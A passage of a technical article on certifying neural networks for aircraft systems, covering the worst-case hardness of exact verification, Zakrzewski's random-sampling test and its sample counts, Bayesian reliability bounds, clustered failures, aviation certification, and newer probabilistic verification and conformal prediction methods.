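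*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this hope is almost certainly false. The result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under this assumption, the running time of any general method must include the size of the network raised to a power proportional to n, even with a single hidden layer. Listing the regions is therefore close to the best possible method for the hardest networks.

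The proof turns a problem about graphs into a network. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Each node has one of k colours, and the problem is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has one input for each colour, and each node has its own number. For each colour, a group of neurons adds 1 to the output when that colour's input equals the number of one of its nodes, and adds nothing when the input is more than 1/8 away from all of those numbers.

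Other neurons check the edges. For each pair of colours, they add 1 to the output when the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the numbers assigned to two nodes that share an edge. Froese and colleagues choose these numbers so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum, so the sum identifies the edge. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if a suitable choice of nodes exists, and otherwise never exceeds 5. A verifier that could establish whether the output ever exceeds 5 would therefore solve the graph problem. Limiting the range of each reading does not make the problem easy, because the construction still works when the inputs are confined to a box.

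The same work shows that a better value of K is also hard to compute. Under the same assumption, the running time for finding the exact Lipschitz constant has n in the exponent, even for one hidden layer. The formulas in Zakrzewski's patent are quick to compute because they give only an upper limit.

These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and a trained network may be far from the worst case. For a deep network, the worst-case number of regions grows roughly as the width to the power nL, where n is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. For the smaller of Jia and Rinard's collision-avoidance networks, with 5 inputs and 5 hidden layers of 50 neurons, that is 50²⁵, or about 3×10⁴². Yet ReluVal checked a property over part of that network's input range in less than a second. The theory rules out only a method that is guaranteed to be fast for every network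 with a long window.

### Counting only possible histories

All the grids so far cover the whole box. Leaving out histories that the signal could not produce can greatly reduce the number of cells. As an illustration, take one signal with a window of 20 readings and 20 intervals per axis, and suppose that the signal can move by at most one interval between samples. As with the rounded readings, each reading after the first then has at most three possibilities, so the number of cells is at most

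20 × 3¹⁹ ≈ 2.3×10¹⁰,

compared with 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, for the whole box. At 20 million a second, the check takes about 20 minutes.

With the limit, each additional reading multiplies the number of cells by 3 instead of 20, but the growth is still exponential. With 40 readings there are up to 8×10¹⁹ cells, and the check takes over 100,000 years. Several signals produce more cells than one signal with the same total number of readings, because each can start anywhere and move independently of the others. Four signals with five readings each also make 20 inputs, but they have up to (20 × 3⁴)⁴ = 6.9×10¹² cells, and checking them takes four days.

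The 20-minute figure also depends on a coarse grid. With K = 1, a grid of 20 intervals per axis leaves a margin of 0.112 for 20 inputs. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 45 intervals per axis. The signal can still move by 0.05 of its range between samples, so each new reading can now fall up to three intervals away in either direction, which leaves seven possibilities. The number of cells rises to at most 45 × 7¹⁹, or about 5×10¹⁷, and the time rises to about 800 years.

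A higher sampling rate makes verification harder, but less so than a longer time span. Suppose the designer keeps the original time span and grid but samples twice as often, giving 39 readings. The signal can then move by only half an interval between samples, so each added reading lies within half an interval of both its neighbours. The verifier can interpolate the added readings instead of giving each its own axis. The number of tests stays at 2.3×10¹⁰, but the margin is larger because the interpolated values can be off by a whole interval instead of half of one. The number of tests therefore depends much more on how far the signal can move during the time span than on how often it is sampled.

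Measurement noise complicates this because the physical quantity changes slowly, but its reading can jump by the full size of the noise from one sample to the next. As with the fuel gauge, the verifier can lay the grid over noiseless histories and add a separate margin for noise, which is K·b·√n if each reading can be wrong by up to b. The rate limit also needs evidence, since a proof that leaves out fast changes is no longer valid if one occurs.

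Another way to use the structure is to lay the grid over the physical state. For the fuel gauge, this made the number of axes independent of the number of sensors. The number of axes can also be independent of the number of delays if the state at the start of the window determines every later reading. A tank that moved completely predictably would need five axes for a window of any length. In flight, the pilot and the air change the tank's acceleration from one sample to the next, and each unknown change adds an axis. With one unknown change between each pair of consecutive samples, a window of 20 readings would need 5 + 19 = 24 axes.

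## The same filter tested at random points

Checking a filter with 20 inputs on a grid would take a computer billions of years, but the same computer can test the filter at ten billion random points in a few hours. Zakrzewski worked out what such a test can establish and described it in a patent application that dates back to a March 2003 filing. The US version followed in 2011. The approach is a Monte Carlo method, which uses random samples to estimate a quantity that would take too long to calculate exactly. Here that quantity is p, the probability that a randomly drawn input lies in the failure set.

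### How many samples are enough

The verifier draws M inputs independently from a chosen distribution, and the network passes only if none of them is in the failure set.

A single random input misses the failure set with probability 1 − p, so M independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^M. The larger p is, the smaller this chance becomes. A network with p ≥ ε therefore passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^M, and the verifier needs

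(1 − ε)^M ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives M ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)). For small ε the denominator is almost exactly ε, so

M ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

With ε and δ both at 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and the test takes 13.8 million samples.

The usual formula for Monte Carlo estimates asks for many more. It comes from the Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that the observed failure rate p̂ falls short of the true rate p by more than ε:

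Pr(p − p̂ > ε) ≤ exp(−2Mε²)

Keeping this below δ requires M ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). For the same ε and δ, that is 6.91×10¹² samples, or 500,000 times as many. The times below assume a microsecond per sample, 20 times slower than Zakrzewski assumed for the grid.

| ε | δ | Samples, no failures allowed | Time | Samples, Chernoff bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.38×10⁴ | 0.01 seconds | 6.91×10⁶ | 7 seconds |
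| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.38×10⁷ | 14 seconds | 6.91×10¹² | 80 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 2.07×10⁷ | 21 seconds | 1.04×10¹³ | 120 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.38×10¹⁰ | 3.8 hours | 6.91×10¹⁸ | 219,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 2.07×10¹⁰ | 5.8 hours | 1.04×10¹⁹ | 328,000 years |

The Chernoff bound requires so many samples because it has to hold for every value of p. The observed rate typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/M), which is largest when p is one-half. Telling a failure rate of 50% from one of 50.0001% takes trillions of samples, but a verifier doesn't need to make that distinction, since a network with either rate is useless. Telling a rate of zero from a rate of one in a million is much easier, because a single failure shows that the rate isn't zero.

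In both formulas, reducing ε increases the required number of samples much more than reducing δ does. Squaring δ, for example from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, only doubles the number of samples. Dividing ε by ten multiplies that number by ten in the zero-failure test and by a hundred under the Chernoff bound.

The shorter test rejects many acceptable networks. A network with failure probability p passes with probability of about δ^(p/ε). For δ = 10⁻⁶, a network with p = ε/10 passes only a quarter of the time, and p must be about ε/130 for a network to pass nine times out of ten.

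After a rejection, Zakrzewski suggests widening the limits to include the largest error observed. If the limit is on the size of the error, widening it doesn't require a new test. Let t be the error size that a random input exceeds with probability ε. The largest of M sampled errors is below t only if all M are, which has probability (1 − ε)^M. The verifier can therefore report the largest observed error as the limit, with the same ε and δ as before.

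The alternative is to retrain the network and test it again. The new test needs new random points, because retraining may have fitted the network to the old ones. Repeated attempts also increase the chance that a bad network passes. If a designer submits 100 networks that all have p ≥ ε, and δ is 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 in 10,000.

A test with 2.07×10¹⁰ samples of 20 inputs uses 4.1×10¹¹ random numbers, so a generator that repeats itself after 2³² numbers, or 4.3 billion, would start again after about 1% of the test. When many processors share the work, Zakrzewski recommends that one of them generate all the points, so that different processors do not test the same ones.

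### The probability of failure after a successful test

An engineer would usually prefer to know how likely the network is to fail in service. Calculating that requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what p might be before the test. With nothing else to go on, Zakrzewski uses a flat prior, which makes all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The overall probability of seeing no failures is then

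∫₀¹ (1 − p)^M dp = 1/(M + 1).

Bayes' rule divides the probability of the result for each p by this total, which gives the density of p after the test:

(M + 1)(1 − p)^M

The mean of this distribution, 1/(M + 2), is also the probability that the next random input will fail. After 13.8 million samples without a failure it is 7.2×10⁻⁸, and after 20.7 billion it is 4.8×10⁻¹¹. Reaching 10⁻⁹ takes a billion samples, or 17 minutes at a microsecond each. The probability that p exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^(M+1), so the Bayesian test needs one sample fewer than the original for the same ε and δ. Under the flat prior, δ does become the probability that p > ε for a network that passed.

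The flat prior treats failure rates of 95% and 5% as equally likely, which is pessimistic for a well-trained network. Zakrzewski therefore tries priors that are flat from 0 up to some limit α and zero above it. These always give a lower expected failure probability. For α = 10⁻⁹ and only a million samples, the expected value is about 5×10⁻¹⁰, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the flat prior. Almost all of the difference comes from the assumed limit, and no number of observed failures could raise the estimate above 10⁻⁹. Zakrzewski recognises this danger and recommends looking for the worst case over a family of priors.

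Reliability researchers have since developed this idea under the name conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a 50% chance that p is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an exact solution for the probability that software will handle its next tasks correctly. With the 50% statement and 20.7 billion samples without a failure, the probability of failure on the next input is at most 1.1×10⁻¹⁰, a little over twice the figure from the flat prior. The least favourable prior puts half its weight on p = 10⁻¹⁰ and half on about 1.6×10⁻¹⁰, which is high enough to raise the failure probability but low enough that the software could still pass the test.

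Under the same approach, testing can be useless without earlier evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the case where the assessor wants confidence that p is below a required bound. Suppose the bound is 10⁻⁹ and the assessor can justify only 50% confidence before the test that the network meets it. The least favourable prior then puts half its weight on exactly 10⁻⁹ and half just above. The test results are equally likely under both values, so the confidence stays at 50% however long the test runs. If the assessor instead starts with 50% confidence that the network meets a stricter bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the 20.7 billion samples reduce the probability that p exceeds 10⁻⁹ to about 8×10⁻⁹.

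### What independence from the number of inputs means

The formula for M does not include the number of inputs, n, so a network with 200 inputs needs as many samples as one with 2. Each sample takes longer, since a network with 30 hidden neurons needs 6,000 multiplications for the input weights instead of 60, but this number grows in proportion to n rather than exponentially. Zakrzewski (2004) concluded in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* that the method was already a viable alternative to the grid on the computers of the time.

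The test bounds the probability of the failure set, which equals its volume when inputs are sampled uniformly from a box of volume 1. In many dimensions, a region can be wide and still have almost no volume. For example, suppose the failure set is a cube that spans a tenth of each input's range. With 2 inputs, its volume is 10⁻², and 2.07×10¹⁰ samples would hit it about 200 million times. With 10 inputs, its volume is 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of hits is 2, and the test misses the cube 13% of the time. With 20 inputs, its volume is 10⁻²⁰ and the chance of a hit is about 2 in 10 billion, so the network would almost certainly pass.

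With 200 inputs, a cube that covered 80% of the range of every input would have a volume of only 4×10⁻²⁰, so the test would miss it too.

Many faults do not shrink like this, because they depend on only a few inputs. If the network fails whenever the newest reading is in the top tenth of its range, the failure set has a volume of 0.1 for any n. If a fault requires five particular readings each to lie in a specific tenth of its range, its volume is 10⁻⁵, and the test would hit it about 200,000 times. For a long window, the dangerous faults are those that require a specific combination of nearly all the readings.

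Even with a known Lipschitz constant, the number of random samples needed to rule out every violation of a given size grows exponentially with n. If the error has Lipschitz constant K and exceeds its limit by s at some input, it also exceeds the limit at every point closer than s/K. These points form a ball that, for s/K = 0.1, has a volume of 0.03 with 2 inputs and 2.6×10⁻²² with 20, provided it lies inside the box. With 20 inputs, hitting the ball with a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁹ would take 8×10²² samples, or more than 100 million years at 20 million samples a second.

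### Drawing whole histories

When the inputs are delayed readings, a uniform draw from the box produces mostly jagged histories, so a network can pass the test even if it fails on every history that could really occur. For example, suppose one signal has a window of 20 readings and can move by at most a twentieth of its range between readings. If the verifier draws every reading separately, each one after the first has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being close enough to the one before. The probability that all 19 are close enough is at most 10⁻¹⁹. In a test with 2.07×10¹⁰ samples, the chance that even one is a history the signal could produce is at most about 2 in a billion.

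Zakrzewski recommends a distribution that reflects how often the system visits each region in operation. When the inputs come from a changing system, he proposes obtaining this distribution by simulation. For a time-delay fuel gauge, the verifier would draw a starting attitude, fuel quantity and temperature, then the pilot's manoeuvres and the gusts. A simulation of the tank would produce the sensor readings over the window. The network would read the whole window, and the verifier would compare its estimate with the simulated fuel quantity at the end of the window. Each simulated flight supplies one sample, so the formula for M still applies. If simulating one reading takes a microsecond, a window of 20 readings extends the 5.8-hour test to about five days.

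Sampling trajectories also makes the test less sensitive to the length of the window. Suppose the network fails during a certain kind of turn. Under the uniform distribution, doubling the sampling rate would add inputs and shrink the failure set. With simulated flights, the probability of failure equals the probability of that turn, whether the window contains 10 readings of it or 20.

The test's result then depends on the simulated flights being representative. An aircraft spends very little time in some conditions, so a test that matches real frequencies will too. A network that always failed in a condition making up 10⁻¹¹ of flying time would have an 81% chance of passing a test with ε and δ at 10⁻⁹. A verifier who cares about such a condition can run a separate test in which every flight enters it.

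A designer might save time by simulating one very long flight and testing the network at every step, but those tests would not be independent. Consecutive windows of 20 readings share 19 of them, and the tank's state changes little in a tenth of a second. Zakrzewski allows that such a flight could replace independent samples in some cases. Salako and Zhao describe the general problem, in which inputs follow a path that enters a failure region and stays there for a while, so failures come in clusters. Their analysis uses a model with two parameters, the overall failure probability p and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure.

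In this model a cluster lasts 1/(1 − λ) evaluations on average, so M consecutive evaluations contain about Mp(1 − λ) clusters. The probability of seeing none is roughly

exp(−Mp(1 − λ)).

When λ = 0.99, clusters are 100 evaluations long, or ten seconds at ten evaluations a second. With p = 10⁻⁹ and M = 2.07×10¹⁰, a network passes with probability 0.81, compared with 10⁻⁹ if the samples were independent. Bringing the probability back down to 10⁻⁹ takes a flight 100 times as long, which cancels the saving.

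If the verifier does not know λ, a clean record could mean either that failures are rare or that they come in long clusters and the test happened to fall between them. Salako and Zhao find situations in which seeing no failures gives less confidence than seeing a few, since isolated failures would be evidence against clustering. They also find that when the assessor starts with too little confidence, continued successful testing can eventually lower it. Assuming independence does no harm in some of their scenarios, but Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case even the slightest correlation can make a claim dangerously optimistic.

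Simulated trajectories also allow the method to be used on networks that a grid cannot handle. The output of a recurrent network can depend on its entire past, so a grid would need infinitely many axes. If the network is stable, the influence of old inputs fades, and a long enough simulated sequence can serve as a sample. In a control loop, the network's outputs affect its later inputs, so the simulation has to include the controlled system. The verifier then only has to decide whether each simulated run ended acceptably, whereas a grid comparison would require knowing the correct command at each moment. However, Zakrzewski expects some of these simulations to be too slow for the number of runs required.

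### From one evaluation to an hour of flight

Aviation requirements are stated per flight hour, and a gauge evaluates its network many times an hour. Zakrzewski takes 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as a typical limit. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this kind of figure as an average: the expected number of times a failure condition occurs over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flying hours.

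At ten evaluations a second there are 36,000 an hour, so the limit for each one is

10⁻⁹/36,000 = 2.78×10⁻¹⁴.

The patent application gives 2.78×10⁻¹³, which is ten times the correct value of 2.78×10⁻¹⁴. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the correct value requires 7.5×10¹⁴ samples. At a microsecond per sample, the test would take 24 years on one processor, or a little over three hours on 65,536 processors.

Dividing by 36,000 is safe even when failures cluster, because the probability of at least one failure in an hour cannot exceed the sum of the failure probabilities for the individual evaluations, whether or not the evaluations are independent.

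The limit may be stricter than necessary, though. Filters and rate limiters downstream often remove a single wrong value before it has any effect. Suppose that the system fails only after three wrong outputs in a row. If evaluations were independent, three consecutive failures would have probability p³, and the requirement would be met with

p = (2.78×10⁻¹⁴)^(1/3) = 3.0×10⁻⁵.

The misprint also affects the patent application's own figure, 6.52×10⁻⁵. Testing for this value takes about 700,000 samples and less than a second.

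Zakrzewski points out that the calculation does not hold for real inputs, because an input that has just entered the failure set is likely to stay in or near it at the next step. Delayed inputs make this worse, because one faulty reading stays in a window of 20 readings for 20 evaluations. It can therefore spoil 20 consecutive outputs, and a filter that waits for three wrong outputs will not stop it.

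The clustering model can be used to calculate the size of the mistake. If a failure follows a failure with probability 0.99, the probability of three in a row is p × 0.99², or 0.98p. The requirement on p is then back to about 2.8×10⁻¹⁴. A network with p = 3.0×10⁻⁵, which seemed adequate when failures were assumed independent, would cause a system failure about once every 90 flight hours instead of once every billion.

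The verifier can avoid this problem by making a simulated hour of flight the unit of the test. It runs the network and the filters behind it for 36,000 steps and counts the hour as a failure if the system fails at any point. With ε and δ at 10⁻⁹, this takes 2.07×10¹⁰ independent hours. The total is again 7.5×10¹⁴ evaluations, but the test needs no assumption about how failures within an hour depend on each other.

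### The dispute over certification

Zakrzewski expected resistance from certification authorities because software verification had long been deterministic. The FAA treats a mistake in design or implementation as an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Probabilities per flight hour describe failures. For errors, the guidance relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting them. A network that gives a wrong output for certain inputs does so every time those inputs occur, so it looks like a design with an error in it. Development assurance was not designed around evidence that such inputs are unlikely.

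A more technical objection is that Monte Carlo simulations leave all the points between their samples untested. Evans and Armellin (2026) raise it in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, a study of networks that steer spacecraft. They argue that the simulations also often miss rare cases. Researchers have also found adversarial examples, inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network fail in unexpected ways. Evans and Armellin conclude that Monte Carlo simulation is unsuitable for safety verification. The same objection appears on a European Space Agency project page, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024).

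Their alternative inserts the network into the spacecraft's equations of motion and approximates the resulting trajectories with polynomials in the starting state. Software splits the set of starting states wherever the approximation is too inaccurate, then bounds each polynomial and adds an allowance for the approximation error. The resulting bounds cover every starting state in the set. The method suits systems with a state of few variables, such as position and velocity. With 20 or more independent readings, the number of pieces would grow as it does with a grid.

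The importance of adversarial inputs depends on where the network's readings come from. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider worst-case definitions of robustness too strong and propose a probabilistic one. That is reasonable for a fuel gauge, whose readings come from a moving tank, not an opponent. A pattern that only a deliberate search could find has a very low probability there, and the random test measures that probability. If an attacker can alter the readings, the sampling distribution does not describe what the network will receive, so passing the test offers no protection.

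Zakrzewski responds to the demand for certainty by noting that even a grid proves only that the network agrees with the reference model, which is a simulated tank. Engineers usually describe the difference between the simulation and the real tank statistically, so in his view a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ only adds to an uncertainty that already exists. He also notes that aerospace engineers already accept Monte Carlo tests for other complicated algorithms. For example, nobody can normally prove that a control policy is optimal when an optimization program has calculated it and stored it in a table, so engineers test it in many simulated flights.

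This is a good argument against treating the grid as a complete proof of safety, but a less convincing one for treating both uncertainties alike. Engineers can measure the simulation's error by filling a real tank, and that error usually varies gradually from one state to the next. Nothing limits the size of the network's error in a region that the random points missed.

He also compares the network to a sensor, whose occasional wrong readings engineers accept as noise. Engineers protect aircraft against random sensor faults by installing several sensors, which rarely fail at the same moment. But copies of one network that read the same signals will all fail together, on every aircraft that runs the software.

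Regulators have since moved somewhat towards statistical evidence. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that the share of code that tests execute, a traditional measure of test quality, means little for a neural network because a single test can execute all of it. The European regulator, EASA, now asks for numerical bounds on how well a trained model performs on new data. The FAA's list of properties that applicants should demonstrate includes expected error and a statistical confidence level.

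Neither regulator has extended this to the most critical functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition of the aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, will cover only the lower two of the four main assurance levels, and its drafters have not agreed on guidance for the upper two. The top level is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, where the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies. EUROCAE, the European body developing the standard with its American counterpart, lists ED-324 on its *WG-114* page as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and Zakrzewski as the working group's secretary.

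## Newer ways to bound the probability of failure

Zakrzewski's random test either passes a network or rejects it. Researchers have since built tools that calculate how far a limit would have to move for a rejected network to pass. Other tools bound the failure probability with certainty, or use one long recording instead of independent samples.

### Moving the limit to fit the samples

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky et al., 2024) presents a toolbox for random testing. The user specifies a safe set for the output and supplies samples from any input distribution. For each sample, the software calculates the signed distance from the output to the edge of the safe set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. For example, if a position y must satisfy |y| ≤ 1, the signed distance is |y| − 1. Each sample therefore yields a single number, however many inputs and outputs the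 network has.

The toolbox offers two rules for the number of samples M. The first is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of samples below any threshold differs from the true probability by at most ε if

M ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

This is nearly the same as the Chernoff bound, but it holds for all thresholds at once, so the user can move the edge of the safe set after seeing the results without running a new test.

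The second rule comes from scenario optimization, which looks for the smallest set that contains every sampled output. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set will miss a new random output with probability at most ε if

M ≥ 1.58 (ln(1/δ) + k)/ε,

where k is the number of quantities that the software adjusts. The toolbox adjusts only the distance θ by which it moves the edge, so k = 1 and θ is the largest signed distance in the sample. If θ is zero or negative, the network passes.

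In the three examples, δ is 0.001, and ε is both the permitted failure probability and the permitted error of the DKW estimate.

| Example | Inputs | ε | Samples, DKW | Samples, scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 4 | 0.001 | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | passed |
| Digit classifier | 784 pixels | 0.01 | 38,005 | 1,251 | did not pass |
| Taxiing aircraft | camera image | 0.1 | 381 | 126 | did not pass |

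Neither rule depends on the number of inputs. A more detailed output set raises k, but M grows only linearly with k. Fitting an ellipsoid to ten outputs means adjusting 65 numbers, which takes about 114,000 samples for ε = δ = 0.001, compared with 12,510 for k = 1. Even 12,510 is more than necessary, because when k = 1, taking the largest signed distance as the new limit is the same as Zakrzewski's step of widening the limit to the largest observed error, and his formula requires only 6,905 samples.

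The small network's inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, and its output had to stay within 20,000 of zero. The scenario rule reduced this limit to 16,221 and the DKW rule to 767, but the smaller limit has a weaker guarantee. Of the sampled outputs, 99.9% fell within it, but this estimate can be off by 0.1 percentage points, so the true share may be only 99.8%.

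In the aircraft example, a network estimated the aircraft's position from noisy camera images, and a controller had to steer it to within 1 metre of the runway's centreline. The new limits were 1.9 metres with the DKW rule and 2.25 metres with the scenario rule. Since ε is 0.1, the DKW rule's guarantee covers only 80% of runs, while the scenario rule's covers 90%.

The 381 simulated runs took two hours, or about 19 seconds each. At that speed, a zero-failure test with ε and δ at 10⁻⁹ would take about 12,000 years.

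### A guaranteed range for the probability

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate a lower and an upper limit that are certain to enclose the probability of a safe output, provided that the inputs follow a known Gaussian distribution. Their algorithm divides the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. It starts with one undecided box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability, then repeats four steps:

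1. Select the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random inputs from this box. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, discard most of the samples whose outputs are far from the limit, which leaves those near the safety boundary.
3. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree cuts the box in two along one axis and then cuts the pieces again, choosing cuts that group similar outputs together.
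4. Bound the output over each piece with CROWN, a method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the layers. Label the piece safe or unsafe if the bounds prove it, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The software can calculate the probability of a box directly, as a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.90 and the unsafe boxes 0.03, the probability of a safe output must be between 0.90 and 0.97. The gap of 0.07 is the total probability of the undecided boxes and the small region outside the starting box.

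Random samples affect only where the algorithm cuts. An unlucky sample can lead to poor cuts and a wide range, but the range will still be correct because CROWN's bounds cover every point in a box. In a random test, by contrast, an unlucky sample can make a bad network pass. The range is guaranteed only for the assumed distribution, so if real inputs follow a different one, their failure probability may lie outside the range.

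Li and colleagues tested nine of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 5 inputs. Running on a graphics processor, the algorithm took between 47 and 386 seconds per network and produced ranges 0.015 to 0.076 wide. A simpler algorithm that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish any of them within two hours. They also tested networks for landing a rocket, whose 9 inputs include the three previous control commands. The algorithm finished these faster, in 13 to 34 seconds, but the ranges were wider, at 0.08 to 0.65.

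Even the narrowest range, from 0.985 to 1, is wide by aviation standards. It limits the failure probability to about 1.5%. Computing it took 47 seconds, after Li and colleagues had tried 250 combinations of settings for that network. A random test with δ = 10⁻⁹ can establish the same 1.5% limit with about 1,350 samples if none of them fails.

More inputs make the problem harder, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode in the worst case. For the rocket, the algorithm stopped when no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻³. Ten halvings bring a box below that threshold, which is about one cut per axis with 9 inputs. With 50 inputs, ten halvings would leave most axes uncut. Cutting every axis once could produce 2⁵⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁵. The regression tree can avoid this if safety depends on only a few inputs, because it can leave the other axes uncut.

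### When only the mean and covariance are known

An earlier method does not need the full input distribution. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use only the mean μ of the inputs and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each input varies and how each pair varies together. A designer can estimate both from recorded windows. By Chebyshev's inequality, an input x then lies with probability at least p in the ellipsoid

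(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p).

If the network maps every point of this ellipsoid to a safe output, it is safe with probability at least p.

The activation functions make this hard to check exactly, so Fazlyab and colleagues replace them with simpler conditions. A ReLU with weighted sum z and output y satisfies y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy. They multiply such conditions by adjustable weights and add them to get one quadratic inequality. The true outputs satisfy it, but some impossible ones may too. Solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem with constraints on the eigenvalues of a matrix, then gives the smallest ellipsoid that the method can prove contains all the outputs.

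Their experiment used random networks with 2 inputs, one layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and 2 outputs. They compared the ellipsoid for p = 0.95 with 10,000 random outputs, but reported no run times.

The calculation grows moderately with the number of inputs, n. For 30 neurons and one output, the main matrix has 34 rows with 2 inputs and 232 with 200, which ordinary solvers can handle. However, a longer window makes the bound much looser. If the network is linear, the inputs are Gaussian and the output has standard deviation s, 95% of outputs lie within 1.96s of the mean. At the same 95% level, the Chebyshev ellipsoid gives a limit of 6.3s for 2 inputs and 63s for 200. If the inputs are known to be Gaussian, these limits fall to 2.4s and 15.3s. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and 200 inputs, the Chebyshev limit is about 447,000s, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

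### Overlapping windows in one recording

A designer can cut a recording of a real signal into thousands of windows, but neighbouring windows share most of their readings. The scenario rule does not cover these windows because it typically requires independent samples from one distribution, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes.

Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition. The designer runs a trained network on K cases held out from training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The error at position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, becomes the limit. The error on a new case is within this limit with probability at least 1 − α if the K cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. This guarantee holds for any number of inputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in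 High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes how to apply the method to networks that label the pixels of an image.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. The probability varies from set to set according to a Beta distribution, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains. With 1,000 independent cases and α = 0.1, it is usually between 88% and 92%.

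Overlapping windows are not exchangeable, even if the individual readings are independent. Some forecasting work, such as *EMForecaster* (2025), treats windows as exchangeable anyway. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, calculate how much the guarantee can suffer. For a trained network that reads L past time points and a recording of T time points, the next error is within the limit with probability at least

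1 − α − (τ + L)/(T − L + 1) − 2β(τ).

The designer can choose the gap τ that gives the best result. The term β(τ) measures how strongly parts of the recording separated by τ steps depend on each other, and is zero if they are independent. The formula also assumes that the signal is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

The loss grows roughly linearly with the window length L. If dependence disappears after 100 steps and the recording has 10,000 time points, the probability falls short of 1 − α by at most 1.5 percentage points for L = 50 and 3.1 for L = 200. With a million time points, these figures fall to about 0.015 and 0.03. For L = 50, reducing the loss to 10⁻⁹ would take 1.5×10¹¹ time points, or about 475 years of recording at ten readings a second.

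Another option is to keep only windows that are far apart. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Popa, Basu and Wells, 2026) studies forecasting models that use delayed readings and their pairwise products. Such a model has 1,326 features for 50 readings and 20,301 for 200. The paper's theory for such large models extends only to well-separated windows. With 50 readings per window and gaps of 100, a million readings yield only about 6,700 windows.

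Dependence causes more trouble if the same data are used for both training and calibration. The leave-one-out method retrains the model without one case and measures the error on that case. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting limits can be far too narrow for time series. The training data still include the cases just after the omitted one, which would not exist yet in a real forecast. Removing those cases as well brought the coverage back close to the 90% target in the paper's simulations.

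If the signal slowly changes, old errors become poor predictors of new ones. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) calibrates on recent errors only and derives how many to keep, since too few make the limit unreliable and too many include outdated behaviour.

### One score for each episode

With many separate recordings, the designer can avoid overlap by calculating one score per recording. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this with calibrating each time step separately and dividing α by the number of steps. For an hour of 36,000 steps and α = 0.1, separate calibration would need about 360,000 recordings, while a single score for the whole hour, such as its largest error, needs at least nine.

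In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a simulated robot at a crossing with three pedestrians. A network read the last four overhead images and estimated whether the robot had kept enough clearance in front of it over the last 16 steps. One version predicted the lowest clearance over those steps directly, while the other predicted the current clearance at every step and combined the stored predictions.

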